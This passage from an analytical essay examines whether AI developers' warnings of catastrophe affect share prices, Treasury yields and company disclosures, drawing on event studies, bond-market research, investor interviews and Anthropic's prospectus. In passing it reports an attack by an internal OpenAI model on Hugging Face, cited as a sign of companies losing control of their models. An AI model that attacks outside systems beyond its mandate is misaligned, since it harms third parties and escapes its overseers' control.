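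That comparison is still rough. By March, investors already knew that Anthropic was moving into security, so they had less to learn, and a warning may have offset the smaller effect of that news on share prices. The February falls also had other causes. According to Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare*, part of Palo Alto Networks' loss came from weak results it had published that week.

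Exact timing helps with this kind of confounding. A researcher who compares prices a few minutes before and after 1 p.m. on 20 February can rule out Palo Alto's results as the cause of any change, because investors had known them for days. But the researcher cannot use minute-by-minute prices to separate the effect of a warning from that of a boast in the same announcement.

Anthropic announced Mythos on a Tuesday in April, but the sharp falls that CRN reported came on Thursday, when the broad market rose. Investors may have needed two days to absorb the news, but something else may also have happened in between. One report connected Zscaler's fall with analysts' mixed views on whether AI would help or hurt the company. An event window that ended on Wednesday would have missed the sell-off, and a researcher who extended it after seeing Thursday's prices would be choosing the window to fit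 the result.

Thursday's largest losers also included Snowflake, down 11.8%, and ServiceNow, down 7.9%. Both sell some security products, but their main business is other software, so fear of hackers poorly explains why they fell so far. They also belong to Gong's comparison group, so reusing that group as the benchmark for the Mythos announcement would subtract part of the announcement's effect.

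Anthropic had given CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks access to Mythos to use for defence, and their shares fell by an average of 5.7%. Shares in Zscaler, Cloudflare and SentinelOne, which CRN does not name among Anthropic's partners, fell by an average of 8.5%. The gap is consistent with investors seeing Mythos as a valuable tool that some vendors had and others lacked, though five companies are too few to rule out chance.

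### A rival's loss and the developer's gain

If investors sold shares in security companies because the warning convinced them that Anthropic's model was powerful, that would be good evidence that such warnings can change professional investors' beliefs, but it would not show how much Anthropic gained.

Security companies' losses may not match an AI developer's gains. If customers who pay security companies $20 billion a year switch to a developer offering the same protection for $2 billion, the security companies lose $20 billion in sales, the developer gains $2 billion, and the customers save $18 billion. The developer could also gain more than its rivals lose if the lower price attracts people who never paid for security before. The gain might also go to a different developer. Digital Today named both OpenAI and Anthropic as threats to the security vendors, so a fall in CrowdStrike's shares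 may partly reflect investors' expectations that OpenAI will gain.

Gong's results are similarly puzzling. Banks should benefit if AI makes it cheaper to replace their old software, and Gong expected them to lose less than the companies that maintain it. They did in February, but they still lost 2.6% against the benchmark over the three days. The price changes therefore don't fit a simple transfer of value from the companies that AI replaces to the companies that use it. Investors may have expected the replacement to be expensive and disruptive before it saved any money.

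A private developer's valuation may not change until its next funding round, months after a warning. By then, the company has usually released new models and reported more revenue.

### Anthropic's backers in September

The obvious substitute is a listed company that owns part of the developer. Amazon and Alphabet, which owns Google, both hold stakes in Anthropic, so a warning that made Anthropic more valuable should make them slightly more valuable too.

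The effect on a backer's share price would be hard to detect because it would be so small. Suppose a backer worth $4 trillion owns 10% of a developer worth $1 trillion. If a warning raises the developer's value by a tenth, the backer's stake gains $10 billion, or 0.25% of the backer's value. If the backer's abnormal returns have a daily standard deviation of 1.5%, a move one-sixth that size would be impossible to see on any single day. Even a warning that doubled the developer's value would raise the backer's shares by only 2.5%.

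Other news followed the staff warnings of early September 2026 too closely for a long window to isolate their effect on share prices. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply were public by Wednesday 9 September, when *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported them. On Saturday, Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development, and Altman supported him. A window of three trading days either side of the 9th ends on Monday the 14th, the first day investors could trade on the essay. Coxon gave up his equity, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, so he had less to gain from a higher share price than most people who leave such a company.

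*Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Alphabet rose almost 2% and Amazon fell about 1.6% that Monday morning. Both companies back Anthropic, but their shares moved by similar amounts in opposite directions, so investors' views of Anthropic were not the main thing moving both. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, argued that if progress slows, the large technology companies can stop building data centres and profit from those they already have. That explanation has little to do with Anthropic's value. Microsoft and Meta also rose that morning. By the close, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta had gained 2.79%, while technology shares had lost 1.67%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

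Chipmakers would lose from such a change, because they sell to the people building the data centres. Nvidia closed 3.4% lower and the S&P 500 about 0.5% lower, according to *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026). With an α of 0 and a β of 1.2, Nvidia's abnormal return was about −2.8%. Even a β of 2 would leave it at about −2.4%, because the market moved so little that day.

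Investors had other bad news to consider. Oil was above $105 a barrel, the yield on ten-year government bonds touched 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that Wednesday. The formula removes much of the effect of oil and interest rates because they affect nearly every share, though not all equally, but it doesn't remove the effect of news about a single company. For example, SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% in Tokyo, but Altman had also said that weekend that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to go public, which would delay SoftBank's chance to sell its shares on the public market.

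Software shares had fallen repeatedly on news that AI was getting stronger, but on 14 September Intuit rose 5.5%, Adobe 5.3% and Autodesk 7.8%. Investors seem to have concluded that AI would threaten these companies less, or at least later. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, suggested another possibility, that software companies would use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Amodei's essay was very alarming for a warning from a chief executive, yet companies that sell equipment for AI lost value and some companies that AI is likely to hurt gained. This is evidence against the idea that frightening warnings reliably raise AI share prices. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that warnings of danger alone raise them, because Amodei also proposed slowing down, which would be bad for Nvidia whether or not AI is dangerous. Luria doubted that the laboratories would slow down.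 If most investors agreed with him, the price moves understate the effect a binding agreement would have.

### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic has had its own share price since 19 November 2026, so its market value no longer has to be inferred from other companies' shares. However, its first day of trading does not measure how investors responded to the warning of existential risk in its prospectus. An event study measures the response to news, and investors had known about the warning for seven weeks. Reuters had reported it on 29 September, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Claude maker warns that advanced AI could be a 'catastrophic' threat*. The first-day gain of 17% was relative to the offer price, which the company and its banks had set when the warning was already public. The warning is also a poor example of one that a company chose to give, because companies must disclose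 their risks by law, as DMNews pointed out in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

The shares have since moved a great deal without any warning of catastrophe to explain it:

- On 20 November, the second day of trading, Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, reported a fall of more than 10% during a wider sell-off in AI shares.
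- On 23 November the shares slid while companies that supply AI infrastructure rose, and Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, pointed to the company's governance and the supply of its shares.
- On the morning of 24 November they were down 9% and below the offer price. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, suggested that a rival backed by Nvidia was one reason.
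- On 4 December they rose 10.98%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

If Anthropic's abnormal returns have a daily standard deviation of 5%, a warning would have to move the shares by about 10% in a day to be distinguishable from ordinary variation. At the first day's closing value of $1.75 trillion, a 10% move is $175 billion. An event study of that one day would therefore probably miss a warning that added $50 billion to the company's value.

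Researchers also cannot yet estimate Anthropic's α and β in the usual way. Gong used about 100 trading days of prices, ending 20 days before each event, and Anthropic will not have been listed for that long until about May 2027. Until then, researchers could subtract the average return of similar companies from Anthropic's, which in effect assumes an α of 0 and a β of 1. But there are few similar companies, and their share prices would react to the same warnings.

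The best way to reduce noise is to average over many warnings. If the daily standard deviation is 5%, the average abnormal return over sixteen unrelated warnings has a standard error of 1.25%, so an average effect of 2.5% would be detectable. Averaging also reduces the effect of unrelated news, such as an interest-rate scare, that happens to fall on the same day as one warning. It does not reduce the effect of product news if the company usually describes a danger when it launches a new model, because news of a launch then affects most of the returns being averaged. Researchers would need to analyse warnings that accompany a launch separately from those that do not, and compare both with launches that carry no warning.

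## What bond yields and news indexes show

In theory, a warning that convinced investors the world might end should raise government bond yields as well as affect the shares of AI companies. No published study seems to have measured how yields respond to such warnings, but economists have measured how they respond to the release of new AI models, which provides new information about what AI can do.

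### Thirty model releases

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term Treasury bonds, which are loans to the US government, fell around these dates and stayed lower for about six weeks. For some lengths of loan, the average fall was more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points).

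A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding it until it repays, so the yield falls when the price rises. A bond that pays $100 in ten years costs $65.95 at a yield of 4.25% and $66.59 at a yield of 4.15%. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, a summary of an earlier version of the research, reports in places that bond prices fell, but yields fell, so prices rose.

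Sixteen of the 30 release dates were in 2025, and many of the periods around the dates overlapped. Andrews and Farboodi therefore estimated the typical change in yields for each day before and after a release, counting any day near two releases towards both, and added up the daily changes. They then repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates to see how often chance alone would produce such a large move.

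For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, the p-value was 0.039 after correction for the number of bonds tested. This is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields. For 30 days on either side, it was 0.132, which most researchers would not count as significant. A second test kept the release dates and shifted the record of yields backwards and forwards in time. Its results were weaker, at 0.080 for the shorter period and 0.150 for the longer one, partly because it had to leave out the releases after early July 2025. The evidence that yields fell around releases is therefore stronger than the evidence that they stayed down for six weeks.

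Andrews and Farboodi also separated good news about AI progress from bad, using Metaculus forecasts of when someone would build a general AI system. The median forecast moved closer to the present around 17 of the releases, which counted as good news, and further away around the other 13. Yields fell significantly around the 17 good-news releases, with corrected p-values of 0.007 for the shorter period and 0.040 for the longer one, but did not change significantly around the other 13.

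Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the average release. Some outsiders see models early. For example, METR, which tests AI systems, had a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Other news could also have moved yields, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank four days before OpenAI released GPT-4. But the results were similar when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any single date. When they dropped two or three, yields still fell around the good-news releases, though for some combinations the result was not statistically significant.

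All 30 dates are product releases, so the study measures the response to capability news. The periods studied also include the open letter of March 2023 and the extinction statement of that May, which came 28 trading days before Anthropic released Claude 2. The study cannot separate the effects of these warnings from those of the releases.

### Why fear of extinction does not explain the fall

In the standard formula for interest rates, adding a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly chance of extinction raises yields by 10 basis points. Yields fell by about that much around the average model release. If new models had only made investors think extinction was more likely, or only made them expect an economic boom, yields would have risen instead.

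Fear of extinction may still have grown and raised yields slightly, while something else lowered them by more. If fear added 5 basis points and a rush to buy safe assets took away 15, the data would show only the net fall of 10.

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether a change in the chance of extinction was the whole explanation. They compared ordinary Treasury bonds with Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices. If two such bonds repay on the same date, the probabilities of extinction and of limitless plenty affect both prices by the same proportion, so the ratio between the prices stays the same. Yet the ratio rose around releases for bonds repaying in nine years or more. Investors must also have changed their minds about something else, perhaps long-run inflation, which erodes the value of ordinary bonds but not of TIPS.

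The size of the fall is another problem for the simplest theory, which attributes all of it to changes in the perceived chance of extinction or limitless plenty. Under that theory, the average release would have lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points over 30 releases. Since a probability cannot fall below zero, investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, or about 59% over thirty years. Bond traders are unlikely to have believed this in 2022. Alternatively, investors would have had to cut their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points per release, or 1.47 points in all.

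These were the two main interpretations in the September 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper. The trade publication Risk.net covered the research under the headline *Rates investors unmoved by stories of AI bliss, or doom*. "Unmoved" is a poor description, because investors bid up the price of government debt when a new model came out, and they would have had no reason to do so if they had thought AI irrelevant to the wider economy. By July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi had concluded that investors take the possibility of economy-wide effects seriously, but that they could not tell from their data which effects investors expect.

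### Six reasons for yields to fall

Economists have proposed several explanations, which differ on what investors learn about AI from a new model.

| Why yields might fall | What investors would have learned |
|---|---|
| People expect their spending to grow more slowly, so they save more. | AI will do less for living standards than they hoped. |
| People think extinction and limitless plenty are less likely, so saving seems more worthwhile. | AI is less likely to transform the world. |
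| Owners of risky assets gain, while people who buy safe bonds expect lower wages and save more. | AI is more powerful than they thought. |
| AI enriches wealthy households, which save much of what they gain. | AI is more powerful than they thought. |
| People fear a disaster that they would survive, and want assets that would still pay. | AI is more powerful and more disruptive than they thought. |
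| Faster growth brings in more tax, which makes government debt safer. | AI is more powerful than they thought. |

The explanations based on slower growth and fewer extreme outcomes come from Andrews and Farboodi's simple model. Maresca proposed the one about unequal gains, Ricardo Caballero the one about wealthy savers, and Chen the one about a survivable disaster. In four of the six explanations, a release lowers yields while convincing investors that AI is more powerful. The fall in yields is therefore no evidence against the critics' assumption that news of AI's power impresses investors.

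In their April 2026 essay *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue that when the economy grows faster, the government collects much more tax revenue but spends only slightly more, because most of its spending does not depend on growth. They cite official estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points more slowly each year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue, while its mandatory spending would fall by only $43 billion. Lending to the government is therefore a bet on growth, even if the lender doesn't realize it.

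They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of yearly growth would make the government's existing debt worth $1.3 trillion more. If investors fully allowed for this, Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points. In the fifteen-day windows around 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points per release. By the same calculation, investors would have needed to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.013 points to produce that fall. A similar fall in yields can therefore mean that investors expect slightly more growth or considerably less, depending on the theory.

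Kung and Paron point out that Congress could give the extra revenue away, as it did when it cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s. Andrews and Farboodi also object that if government debt had become safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but its price showed no clear pattern around releases. This is not decisive, because a government can also reduce the real value of its debts through inflation, which such insurance does not cover. But lower expected inflation would not explain why yields also fell on TIPS, Treasury bonds that already protect their owners against inflation.

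None of the six explanations accounts for yields falling on good news about AI progress but not rising on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not very bad. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast rose even around the 13 disappointing releases, by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. Nearly all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast stayed above 95% afterward and had little room to rise.

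### Open and closed models

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, while customers can use a closed model only through the developer or its partners. The models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examined what happens when open models are included. Its sample had 47 models released between late 2022 and August 2025, 23 open and 24 closed.

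Long-term yields again fell by about 10 basis points around the median release of a closed model, but they rose by about 10 around the median release of an open one. Across all 47 models, the effect was hard to distinguish from zero. The rises and falls roughly cancel, which removes most of the puzzle about the size of the cumulative fall.

In Björkegren's more detailed estimates, which allow for overlapping releases, thirty-year bond yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed-model releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. The rise is less certain than the fall, and in some checks it was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. The difference between the two kinds of release was more robust, and it did not seem to come from the models' quality or, among open models, from whether a Chinese laboratory had made them.

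This study also examines capability news, but its result has some bearing on catastrophe. Many people who warn about AI consider open models especially dangerous, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Björkegren quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calling open release "just sheer catastrophe". Yields rose when developers released open models, as they should if bond investors agreed.

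Yields would also rise if investors expected faster growth, more corporate borrowing or higher inflation. Open models can cost 70% to 90% less to use than equally capable closed ones, so investors may expect them to spread through the economy and speed up growth. Many more companies might borrow to adapt such models and run them on their own computers. Expected inflation also rose around open releases, and the yield on thirty-year TIPS, which are indexed to inflation, rose by only 7 to 9 basis points. Fear of extinction is not a reason to expect higher prices, so at least part of the rise in ordinary yields probably has another cause.

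Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought Metaculus forecasts forward and those that pushed them back, but Andrews and Farboodi got some of their clearest results by separating the two. Andrews and Farboodi also got similar results when they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open. There are so few releases to study that a small change to the list can alter the conclusion.

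Researchers could also use Björkegren's method to compare releases that carried a serious warning with those that did not. If yields moved the same way around both kinds of release, bond investors probably learned little from the warnings that they did not learn from the models themselves. The comparison would need to control for the models' abilities, since developers are likely to give their most serious warnings about their strongest models.

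The overall level of yields is a much worse measure of fear than changes around particular dates. By September 2026, long-term Treasury yields were at their highest for years. According to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), commentators attributed this partly to the quantity of bonds that companies were selling to pay for AI. In Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), the investor Thomas Urano put capital spending at $750 billion to $850 billion a year and compared it to a federal stimulus package. When companies borrow on that scale, they compete with the government for lenders and can push yields up. Warnings of extinction also increased in 2026, so it would be easy to attribute to fear a rise in yields that came partly from borrowing to build data centres.

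### A news index without extinction

Researchers can also measure fear of AI in newspapers and test whether investors price it as a risk. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and found 7,787 that contained both a term for AI and a term for risk or uncertainty. Their share of the newspaper's articles grew from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025.

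Shen used software to identify 18 topics from words that tend to appear together, and kept the 14 that were clearly about AI risk. Shen then matched their vocabulary to seven risk categories in an MIT catalogue. For each category that matched, Shen built a daily index of coverage and calculated how far each day's coverage was above or below the level predicted from the previous day's. A company has high exposure to a category if its shares tend to rise on days when coverage of that category is unexpectedly heavy.

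The category closest to the warnings in this debate is "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". None of the 14 topics matched it, so Shen had no index to test. The newspaper did cover the subject, and Shen cites one of its headlines, "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction", as an obvious example of AI risk. But such articles did not form a separate topic that the software could match to the safety category.

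Four categories did produce an index: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only misinformation was reliably connected with returns. After adjustment for known influences on returns, such as company size, the fifth of companies most exposed to misinformation earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least exposed fifth, or roughly 6% to 7% a year.

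The label "misinformation" is misleading, because the index comes entirely from one topic that covers elections, government policy, online platforms and AI regulation. Most of its peaks coincide with news such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act, the White House's executive order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, an agreement between governments in 2023. Shen therefore interprets it as a measure of how clear AI policy is. In this reading, companies with high exposure to the index do well when the rules become clearer and badly when they are uncertain, so investors want a higher return for owning them. That is plausible, but the index measures only the amount of coverage, so an article about a law that reassured companies and one about a law that alarmed them would both raise it.

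The evidence for the extra return is mixed. Without the adjustments, the difference was 0.43% a month and not statistically significant. Shen varied the method to calculate 75 versions of the adjusted difference. Of these, 24 were significant, 14 of them only at the lenient 10% level. A separate analysis of individual companies gave stronger support, with a positive and significant result in all 30 versions. The result also held in the years before ChatGPT, so the later surge in AI news cannot be its only source.

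A more serious problem is that the measured exposures may not last. When Shen measured them again the following month, the gap between the highest and lowest groups had shrunk by about 95%. Much of the original gap was probably due to chance, which makes it harder to say what risk the investors were being paid to take.

A working index of safety news might have been unrelated to returns even if investors were terrified, because a general fear of extinction should affect all shares alike. An index of smaller disasters, such as AI-assisted attacks on banks, would be more informative, because those disasters would hurt some companies much more than others.

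### Which shares gain when a model comes out

Bond yields respond to the prospects of the whole economy, but a new model can also change which companies investors expect to profit. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied this in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, using records from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to more than 400 AI models. The records run from January 2024 to April 2026 and cover 380 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. For each week, they measured every American company's exposure, meaning how closely its shares had followed the growth of AI use over the previous 13 weeks. They then compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth.

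The table gives the average lead of the high-exposure shares from the day of a model's release to five trading days later. "Frontier" releases here are those by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| | 29 frontier releases | 36 other releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of high-exposure shares | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| After adjustment for other known influences on returns | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The adjusted lead of 0.9% is significant only at the 10% level, and 0.3% is indistinguishable from zero. The calendar of releases also includes DeepSeek's R1 model twice, on the day it came out in January 2025 and again a week later, when American markets reacted to it. Choosing a date because prices moved that day can distort the average.

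These results also concern capability news. They suggest that investors learn something from an important new model about which companies will benefit. However, Andrews and Farboodi found mostly ordinary movements in the S&P 500 and in Nvidia's shares around the model releases they studied. Investors may therefore be moving money between companies without valuing the whole market more highly.

The companies that gain are not necessarily the ones that build AI. AppLovin, which helps mobile app makers advertise, had the highest exposure in the S&P 500. The chipmaker AMD had one of the lowest, and the average for high-technology companies was close to zero. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares during the period, so the study cannot show how a release affected either company's value.

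High-exposure shares also outperformed in weeks without a frontier release, by an average of 0.34%, compared with 0.60% a week over the whole period. Much of their lead therefore did not depend on announcements. Investors may have gradually raised their expectations as they watched people use AI, or they may have been earning a reward for risk.

If warnings work by convincing investors that AI is powerful, high-exposure shares should also rise more than other shares after a warning that comes without a new model. Researchers could test this by applying Borri and colleagues' measure to the staff warnings of September 2026, but only over a very short period, because Amodei called for a slowdown a few days later.

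## What investors and companies say and do

Prices and yields show what investors did but not why. Journalists have asked a few investors for their reasons. Companies reveal some of their thinking in their filings, their advertisements and the political campaigns they fund.

### A blunder or a sales pitch?

Coxon's resignation post of September 2026 had more than 110 million views on X within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Some commentators saw a terrible blunder by a company weeks away from selling shares, while others thought the company was deliberately marketing fear.

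The marketing theory doesn't easily explain what some Anthropic researchers have said. A company posing as the responsible guardian of a dangerous technology would be unlikely to announce that it didn't know how to control it. Hubinger also said that current models posed little risk and that he feared the successors those models might help build, as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported. A marketer who wanted today's Claude to look formidable would not have mentioned the low risk of current models. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable models, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept going, which doesn't flatter his employer.

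But "blunder" is an odd word for Hubinger's statement, because little of it was new. Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10% to 20%, and Musk had put it as high as 20%. A year earlier, Amodei himself had told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

Hubinger may simply have been answering a former colleague honestly, whatever the effect on the share sale. In a discussion among editors at the technology news site TechCrunch, Kirsten Korosec thought that sincere worry and commercial advantage could coincide, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). She suspected that investors might now pay more for models that seem more dangerous. Her colleague Sean O'Kane thought recent incidents, such as an attack by an internal OpenAI model on the AI company Hugging Face, looked less like polished publicity than like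 companies losing control of their own models. Investors who agreed with him would have a reason to pay less.

### What four people told Axios

That week Axios also looked into whether the warnings worried investors. Its article *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* quotes two analysts and two investors but does not explain how Axios chose them.

Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" when Axios asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse. He said that whether a company ends civilization "isn't necessarily a question that comes up in our meetings". If he is right, warnings of extinction neither deter investors nor obviously attract them. Still, years of alarming headlines could persuade investors that AI is immensely powerful, even if in meetings they discuss only the revenue they expect that power to bring.

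Only Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, gave an answer close to what the critics believe. As Axios paraphrases his argument, companies and governments facing such a serious threat will have to buy AI to defend themselves. This differs from the five mechanisms that critics usually propose because the danger itself creates customers. The argument is plausible for cyberattacks, since a bank that fears thieves using AI may well buy AI to keep them out, but it is much less plausible for extinction, which no bank can prevent by buying AI.

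Singh's quoted words are milder. He said investors were focusing on the revenue opportunity, and that so much attention is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the meetings where a company pitches its shares. Almost any widely read story would have brought that benefit.

According to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), Jensen Huang of Nvidia has made a similar argument about the cybersecurity industry, suggesting that some talk of doom is meant to drum up business for it. If so, it did not work well in the spring, when shares in security companies fell after the news about Mythos.

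Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Axios that investors were "all over the map". He said some feared that talk of doom would backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the company, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller share. In the earlier worked example, investors had to be nearly certain that the state would take half of the best outcome before an impressive warning stopped raising the company's value to them. Kedrosky did not estimate how likely investors thought a government stake was.

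Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the financial firm Siebert, said he was far less worried about extinction than about "operational or security failures with real financial consequences". He cited CrowdStrike, which lost a good part of its market value after it released a faulty software update. Asset pricing theory would predict this greater concern about operational failures, because shareholders survive them and lose money.

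Axios concluded that the potential for apocalypse was "surprisingly bullish" for AI companies in the short term. One of its four interviewees supports that conclusion. The subject sometimes comes up in investors' conversations. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the interviewer raised models "going rogue" and asked an analyst what kind of risk this posed to Anthropic's investors. The analyst's own questions for the company were about how much of the computing capacity it needed for 2027 and 2028 was already under contract.

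Even a large and careful survey of investors could mislead, because interviewees lose nothing by giving wrong or flattering answers, and people often don't know what changed their minds. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can end up in court, and one that buys an advertisement has spent money it could have used elsewhere. A company's actions are therefore better evidence of what it expects to gain or lose from fear, though they don't show whether it is right.

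### Extinction among the risk factors

The marketing site The State of AI wrote that discussing existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic over the previous five years because it helped the company stand out. Anthropic's prospectus was different because the company could be liable for what it told share buyers there.

Anthropic introduced itself by its mission on the cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It said it is a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of other people it affects and a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The filing's risk factors begin on page 26.

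Anthropic hedged the famous phrase by presenting it as a worry that some people have. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company discussed concerns that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic said the risk would be greatest if people misused such systems, turned them into weapons or let them act with great autonomy. Nolan notes an admission that the concern exists "within our organization". Hubinger, by contrast, had written that "we" believe it. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic distanced itself from the concern, pointing to the passive voice and to the way the company treated most problems of AI disobeying its makers as ordinary engineering.

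In September, O'Kane had joked that Anthropic's lawyers were working out how to tell investors that the technology might destroy humanity and that this would have a material adverse effect on the business. The real document came close to the joke. The table lists some of the dangers Ortutay describes alongside some ordinary business risks.

| What could go wrong | What it could mean for Anthropic |
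|---|---|
| Its models develop too fast for adequate safety measures | Safety incidents, intervention by regulators, a damaged reputation |
| Any developer's advanced AI causes a serious accident | Public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" |
| It cannot get enough computing power | Models that fall behind competitors', and customers it cannot serve |
| Regulators put new requirements or charges on data centres | Difficulty in doing business |
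| A large customer leaves | Weaker finances |

In each case the company describes the harm to itself. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected to this and called for a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone else. But risk factors exist partly to protect a company from shareholders who might later sue, claiming they weren't warned. An extinction would leave no shareholders or courts, so the warning is legally useful mainly for disasters that people survive. Anthropic wrote about those disasters in more practical terms. In a passage quoted by Nolan, it doubts whether even the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

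The length of Anthropic's risk section is weak evidence of how alarming it is, though some journalists treated it as a sign. Ortutay counted 93 pages out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. But a chart published by Mills shows that Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words on its risk factors, more than two-thirds of Anthropic's total, and few people expect quantum computers to cause human extinction. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary matters such as leases and debts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the existential risks appear in the same list as slowing revenue growth.

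Anthropic also kept the phrase in its public filing after it had become news. Four weeks earlier, Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) had quoted it from an unpublished version and observed that few if any companies had ever told investors such a thing. Anthropic may have kept the phrase because it thought it harmless or even helpful, or just as easily because its lawyers thought deleting it would look terrible in a later lawsuit.

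The critics can find better support in parts of the prospectus where the company had more freedom. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders wrote of AI that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". The letter thus presents the danger as a consequence of the power, in a document meant to sell shares. Ortutay suggests that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. Mowshowitz also reads the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the process Hubinger had named as the source of his fear. An investor who believed both men would conclude that Anthropic's success depends on a dangerous process.

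Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, according to a summary in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). If the company knew that caution won customers, it would have had some reason to tell investors, although lawyers rarely make promises when they write risk factors.

### What the largest companies leave out

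If investors generally rewarded talk of catastrophe, companies that already have shareholders should include it in their public documents. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 annual reports, policies and other documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. A language model marked each passage that acknowledged any of 24 risks from AI, and people reviewed every classification.

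Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk, compared with an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. The table shows the share of companies that acknowledged each of several risks. "Misalignment" means AI acting against the goals of its designers or users, and "dangerous capabilities" are skills such as deception or self-copying that could enable mass harm.

| Risk | Largest 100 | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
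|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Companies or states racing at the expense of safety | 0% | 0.9% |

Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose AI, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment. Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between companies' acknowledgements of risks and 272 experts' ratings of their severity.

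Weapons and cyberattacks are the exception, since experts rated them among the most severe risks and many companies mentioned them. Singh's argument also applies best to these dangers. But a bank that mentions AI-assisted hacking is probably describing a threat to its own accounts, which its shareholders would expect to hear about.

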